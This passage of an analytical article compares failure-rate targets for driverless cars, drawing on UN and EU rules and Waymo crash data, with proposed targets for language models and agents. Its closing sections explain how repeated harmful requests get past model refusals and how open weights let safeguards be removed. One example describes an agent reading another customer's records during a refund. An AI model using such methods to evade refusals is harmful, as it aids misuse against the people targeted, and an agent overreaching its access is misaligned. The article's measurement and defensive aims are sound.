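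Both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after release. The rules assume that the software does not keep learning in the vehicle, a condition that aviation regulators also impose on the first learned components they approve.

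Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. The draft instead has requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Taken literally, this forbids any collision that is the vehicle's fault. No manufacturer could demonstrate by testing that its vehicles will never cause a collision, so in practice the safety case has to show that the remaining risk is reasonable.

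Neither text yet binds manufacturers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted only if no more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative has described a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

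### A careful driver or a fixed rate?

The comparison with a careful driver depends on who that driver is. A proposed amendment to the UN forum's draft guidance would leave that largely to manufacturers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. They could model a reference driver, judge the vehicle's behaviour directly or combine several approaches. No approach would be preferred, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)).

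The Scottish Law Commission lists three options for how safe an automated vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Its report also includes the views that all three standards are too low and that any standard must be measurable.

The careful driver is a good standard for a single situation. Engineers can work out when an attentive driver would notice a cyclist and start braking, and expect the vehicle to do at least as well. The standard also adapts to conditions, since careful drivers slow down on icy roads and near schools. Regulators can't use a fixed failure rate to judge a particular manoeuvre, but they can check a fleet's record against it and apply the same limit to every company.

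A whole fleet can be held to the standard of a careful driver only if someone gives that driver an accident rate. Suppose careful drivers have half as many fatal crashes per mile as average ones. A company that accepted this figure as its target would need twice as much failure-free driving to demonstrate it as a company that used the average. The UN rules don't set a rate, so two companies could both claim to match a careful driver and mean different levels of safety. Setting a fixed rate for each type of service, and using the careful driver as the standard for individual manoeuvres, would avoid this problem.

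### How many miles a claim needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, matching that rate with 95% confidence takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

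Even driving this distance would show only that the vehicles are no worse than average drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

Demonstrating the European figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. At that speed, the American rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the European figure is nearly three times stricter. At 15 miles per hour, a more likely average in a crowded city, the test would take 450 million miles.

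### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes crash data for the miles its cars drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, these miles totalled 271 million: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total is close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault. The percentages and differences published by Waymo, including a figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, imply roughly these counts:

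| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but are calculated as if the human figures were exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, all three reductions are too large to be due to chance.

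The evidence for a reduction in serious injuries is recent. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At the human rate implied by the table, about 12 such crashes would be expected over that distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about 2. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been as small as 40%.

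Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 84% fewer that injured cyclists and 84% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The pedestrian figure implies about 6 crashes where 82 would be expected, with an interval of roughly 84% to 97% for the reduction. The motorcyclist figure is based on about 6 crashes where 38 would be expected, so the true reduction could be from about 66% to 94%.

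At the national fatality rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human driving would have led to about three deaths in 271 million miles. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another of them. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another vehicle.

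Waymo's car doesn't appear to have caused either death, but the human rate also includes deaths that the driver did not cause. If these were the only two, Waymo's true death rate could be from about a twelfth of the human rate to nearly two and a half times it. The upper end would be unlikely for cars that have so few serious crashes, but the deaths alone can't rule it out. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 580 million miles in total with no more deaths.

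Waymo is further from demonstrating the European example rate. At 25 miles per hour, its distance equates to about 11 million hours of driving, in which that rate would permit about one death. To demonstrate the rate, the fleet would have needed nearly three times as many hours with no deaths.

The difference between the two outcomes is mostly due to how often each occurs. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a crash with serious injuries about once in five million miles, roughly 20 times the national rate of deaths. A fleet with no serious crashes could therefore show that it matches the human rate after 14 million miles.

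### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo supplies the crash reports and calculates the comparison, so independent studies are valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate implies about 64 crashes, enough to narrow the reduction to between roughly 60% and 76%.

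This confirms that Waymo has a large advantage, but it also shows how much the comparison depends on the benchmark. Waymo's figure for human drivers works out at 3.8 per million miles for injury crashes alone, almost as high as the IIHS figure for crashes. The studies cover different distances and may define crashes differently, so the figures need not conflict. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

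The crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare partly because their crashes are reported differently. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas many minor crashes between human drivers are never officially recorded. A human benchmark that omits these unrecorded crashes makes the automated fleet look worse than it is, while overcorrecting for them makes it look better. Reporting rules can also change, as NHTSA's did in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). This is less of a problem for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

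Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Suppose that 40% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark hurt only people in the car being counted. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, a fifth of its expected injury crashes would disappear without any improvement in driving. Correcting for this would lower Waymo's reduction from 82% to 77%, so empty miles probably account for only a small part of the reduction.

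Waymo also compares its cars with average drivers, including drunk and reckless ones, while the UN rules refer to careful drivers. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, the expected number would fall from 58 to 29. Waymo's three crashes would still be 90% fewer, and at least about 70% fewer after allowing for chance. The conclusion about serious injuries would therefore still hold, but a stricter benchmark for deaths would increase the required distance, which is already more than Waymo has driven.

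The result applies only to similar roads. Waymo compares its crash rates with human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude motorways. A good record in city traffic is weak evidence about driving at 110 km/h, where a car has less time to react and crashes are more severe.

### New software and new cities

Waymo updates its software, so more than one version drove the 271 million miles, and a strict statistical claim applies only to the version that did the driving. At Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week, a version used for a month would cover some 17 million miles. If it had no serious crashes over that distance, that would be just enough to show that it was no worse than human drivers at avoiding them. The same distance without a death would only show that its death rate was no more than about 16 times the human rate.

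An update that improves the network can still make the whole car worse, as happened in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation. Every car that receives a faulty update also has the same fault, so crashes may come in clusters. The usual confidence intervals assume independent crashes, so they would understate that risk.

The record across versions is still useful evidence about how well Waymo tests its updates. Waymo reported reductions in serious crashes of 92% after 170 million miles, 94% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 95% after 271 million. If the human crash rate is held constant, each percentage corresponds to a total of about three crashes, which suggests few or no new ones in the last 100 million miles. This is good evidence that no update in that period made the cars much worse at avoiding serious crashes. It doesn't prove that the software improved, because there would have been a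 17% chance of seeing no new crashes even if the earlier rate had continued.

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that leads to recalls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, where children might be crossing. A fleet can do this many times without hitting anyone, so the behaviour may not appear in injury figures. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, a situation few test miles would have included. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision.

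New cities change the mix of inputs, as the extra red-light runners did in the simulation example. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the IIHS result. Austin and Atlanta make up only 11% of Waymo's miles, so the combined figures mostly reflect Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Waymo has driven too few miles in Atlanta to test its serious-injury record there separately. At the average human rate for the five areas, human drivers would have had about 1.8 serious crashes over the same distance, so cars no better than human drivers would have a 16% chance of having none. Two serious crashes in Atlanta would hardly change the overall reduction. Waymo's charts sensibly show individual cities only when they have enough miles for a comparison, but a company entering a new city won't yet have that evidence.

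Regulators deal with these changes partly through monitoring. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences without delay and submit a yearly report comparing the fleet's performance with the assessment made before approval. The vehicle's data recorder must also identify the software version in use at each recorded event. If an authority also knew the hours driven with each version, it could calculate a separate rate for each instead of assuming that the old record still applies.

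## Can such targets be set for language models and AI agents?

Regulators could set a failure-rate target for a language model that does one well-defined job, but nobody has yet found a convincing way to set or check one for a general-purpose model. Waymo can count miles and compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Chatbot use has no natural unit like the mile, and users may ask for anything. An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, can also delete files or issue refunds. Several researchers have nevertheless proposed numerical limits, and others are developing ways to estimate very rare failures.

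### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make the proposal closest to aviation's method. They observe that the EU AI Act and similar rules require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their certification scheme, a public authority first chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variations that the certificate covers, ε. An assessor, who needs no access to the model's internals, then samples its behaviour and checks whether an upper bound on its failure probability is below δ.

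The sampling method, called RoMA, starts from a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The assessor then:

1. makes many randomly altered copies within ε, for example with added glare or noise;
2. records the highest confidence score that the model gives to any wrong answer for each copy;
3. checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and mathematically transforms them if they don't;
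4. uses the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold.

An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs that the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The fitted curve gives a probability even for failures that never occurred in the sample, so the result depends heavily on the curve's shape. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5, six standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, a score would exceed the threshold about once in a billion times. A logistic curve with the same average and standard deviation looks similar but has heavier tails, and under it a score would exceed the threshold about once in 53,000 times. With a hundred samples, the check in step 3 would often fail to distinguish the two curves.

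The experiments that Levy and Perl cite don't reach such low probabilities. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. On language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

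Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide this limit among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs, but report no measured failure rate. They also compare an hourly limit with a probability per altered image. At ten images a second, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if every error caused a failure.

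Sampling error is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the averaged results are distributed. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, 500 million times as many as the zero-failure bound requires. gRoMA also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a network that missed every wheelchair user in clear conditions could still pass.

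Separating the two stages is a good idea because it forces someone to state publicly how much risk is acceptable. The statistical method could support a claim that small disturbances rarely change a model's answer, but not a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

### Why integrity levels transfer only in part

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives reasons to doubt that any such number would be enough. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it was reposted in June 2026. She recommends borrowing system-level risk assessment from safety engineering but sees two obstacles to borrowing the rest.

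Safety integrity levels (SILs) are hard to apply to learned models for two reasons. First, a SIL starts from a tolerable risk, which is hard to set when a model can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Second, a SIL depends on techniques such as code analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing, which don't carry over well to learned models because engineers design the training process but not the behavior a model learns from it.

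Khlaaf also compares general-purpose models with aircraft, noting that aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She proposes defining an operational design domain for AI systems that lists the application, the users, the system's entry points, the groups it might harm and the assets at risk. A company that used one model for both medical advice and marketing would need a separate assessment for each use.

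Levy and Perl's first stage partly answers the objection about tolerable risk, since an authority can choose a limit without knowing every way a model might fail. It doesn't answer the second objection, because a sampling test can't replace the work meant to prevent design errors.

### Proposed limits for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly don't use failure rates. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with aviation's 10⁻⁹ target and Britain's nuclear limits. British regulators consider a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ broadly acceptable. AI companies instead set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. In one company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier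 Safety Frameworks* (2025), the condition depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and doesn't include a probability.

Many companies also measure "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, each increase would look modest, but the tenth model would be 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

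In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the limit for human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This follows aviation's principle that worse outcomes must be rarer, but how much rarer is a judgement. Russell says that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article also quotes technology executives who put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%. Those estimates exceed his limit by a factor of at least ten million, but they have no time period and aren't measurements. According to NDTV, Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

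The figures are much higher in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses these figures as inputs and stresses that they are illustrative.

Expected harm is another possible unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each type of misuse as

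expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

For example, if 10,000 cyberattacks were attempted each year, 1% succeeded, and each success caused $1 million of damage, the annual harm would be $100 million. A model that doubled the success rate would add another $100 million a year.

Their main benchmark is $1 billion of added harm a year. It comes from laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Under their central assumptions, a highly capable model would meet the benchmark only if safeguards cut its exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of the level under open public access. This implies that open access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

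Anterola and colleagues say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They acknowledge that the Californian figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. The calculation is therefore more useful as a guide to what an auditor would have to measure than as a limit.

Even a well-supported limit would depend on how many kinds of harm it covered. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends stricter thresholds when an assessment considers fewer types of harm. British aviation regulators could divide their limit among an assumed hundred failure conditions, but there is no agreed list of failure conditions for a general-purpose model.

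### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given question. They alter a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then correct for this by dividing each answer's weight by how many times more likely the altered model was to give it than the original. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of an answer.

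This method, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Without it, 500 harmless answers would show only that the probability of a harmful answer is below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But the estimate applies to one exact question, and even innocuous rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what happens when a model receives many more questions than its testers can ask. They measured the probability that each test question produces a harmful answer, and then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous questions. If only one question in n has a probability above p, they assume that for large n

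log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a and b to the test results. Using 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That accuracy would help a developer decide where to add safeguards, but a factor of ten is a whole SIL. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and assumed that real questions resemble the test questions.

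Estimates down to 10⁻⁹ exist only for a much simpler problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular word or word fragment next. Their method breaks this rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one in ten chance have a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. The method searches the model's internal states for ones that come progressively closer to producing that word or fragment.

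Earlier researchers had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to check such estimates. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that sample, so even the reference values are noisy for events this rare. The models had only one, two or four layers. Some older methods often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest events, and another tended to overestimate them. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to another. These methods do not yet let a developer show that a full-size model produces dangerous advice less than once in a billion answers.

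### What agent tests measure

Researchers usually score agents by the share of tasks they complete. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, whether an agent's confidence predicts its success, and safety. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

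Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. Agents handled tool failures well but were often sensitive to rewording.

These scores are not failure rates. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1.

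Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety measure multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity, which is closer to the calculations in IEC 61508. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. But the customer-service test has only 130 runs per model, so even with no severe violations, the zero-failure bound on their rate would be 2.3%, or about 11% if repeated runs of a task always gave the same result.

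### Per action, per task or per hour?

Suppose an agent makes an error in one action out of 10,000 and takes 1,000 actions a day. It makes 0.1 errors a day on average, or about 36 a year. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 if it is treated as a probability of failure on demand. But an agent that runs all day falls under the hourly measure, and its rate of 0.1 errors per day, or about 4.2 × 10⁻³ per hour, is more than 400 times too high even for SIL 1.

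The result changes if only some errors are dangerous:

| Share of errors that are dangerous | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

If one error in 1,000 is dangerous, a single agent has a dangerous failure about once in 27 years, but 10,000 copies together have about one a day. To support that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need 30 million actions without a dangerous failure. Ten thousand copies could perform them in three days. This is feasible if the tasks are representative and someone would notice every dangerous action.

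A task is a better unit than an action if only the final result matters. If each task takes 50 actions, one action in 10,000 goes wrong, and any error ruins the task, about one task in 200 fails. For a chatbot, the number of queries matters more. At two billion queries a day, a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query would mean about two failures a day. A target for a language model therefore has to state the unit and the amount of use.

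### A wrong answer is not a dangerous failure

Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. In this test, a harmful request resembles a demand on a safety function, and the function fails if the model complies. The first column of results uses the model's single most predictable answer, and the last uses 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request:

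| Model | Harmful answers, one attempt | SIL band by size alone | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | None | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | SIL 1 | 74.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | SIL 2 | 17.9% |

The SIL column shows only how large these rates are. None of the models has a SIL, and harmful requests arrive far too often for the per-demand measure to apply. Olmo gave one harmful answer out of 313, so at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is in the SIL 1 band.

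A harmful answer in this test might not hurt anyone, because the user may not act on it or may already have the information. The test also might not count a failure that does cause harm, such as a wrong medicine dose given in reply to an innocent question. The test's labels come from another language model, which can make mistakes.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task. For example, an agent might read another customer's records before completing a refund correctly, and a test that checked only the refund would miss this. Before setting a target, an assessor would have to define which actions are dangerous in each use, as aircraft engineers do when they classify failure conditions.

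### Unlimited uses and deliberate attacks

That list is manageable for an agent that can only look up orders and refund up to $50, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that a model's capabilities depend on the tools and software around it. An assessor can learn little from a chatbot's failure rate about how often the same model will fail once it can run code. In Levy and Perl's certificate, ε covers variations of chosen inputs, so it doesn't define which jobs the model may do.

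A more basic problem is that some users search for failures. In terms of Ladkin's urn, these attackers look for the black balls instead of drawing at random. The measured failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, and attackers change that mix when they reword a request or try a known trick.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a model's refusals. If the request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The last column of the table above shows how quickly this can happen with requests that used no special tricks.

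Levy and Perl's certificate excludes attackers, as do the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues. Jones and colleagues simulate people seeking dangerous information, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their questions to the model. These choices make measurement possible, but the resulting figures provide little information about deliberate misuse.

A target for misuse could instead limit an attacker's chance of success within a fixed amount of effort. If a company blocked an account after ten attempts, the attacker in the example would have about a 0.1% chance of success per account. The company would also have to measure how easily people open new accounts and how often better attacks appear. It can't impose such a limit on a model whose weights it has published, because anyone with a copy can make unlimited attempts or remove the safeguards.
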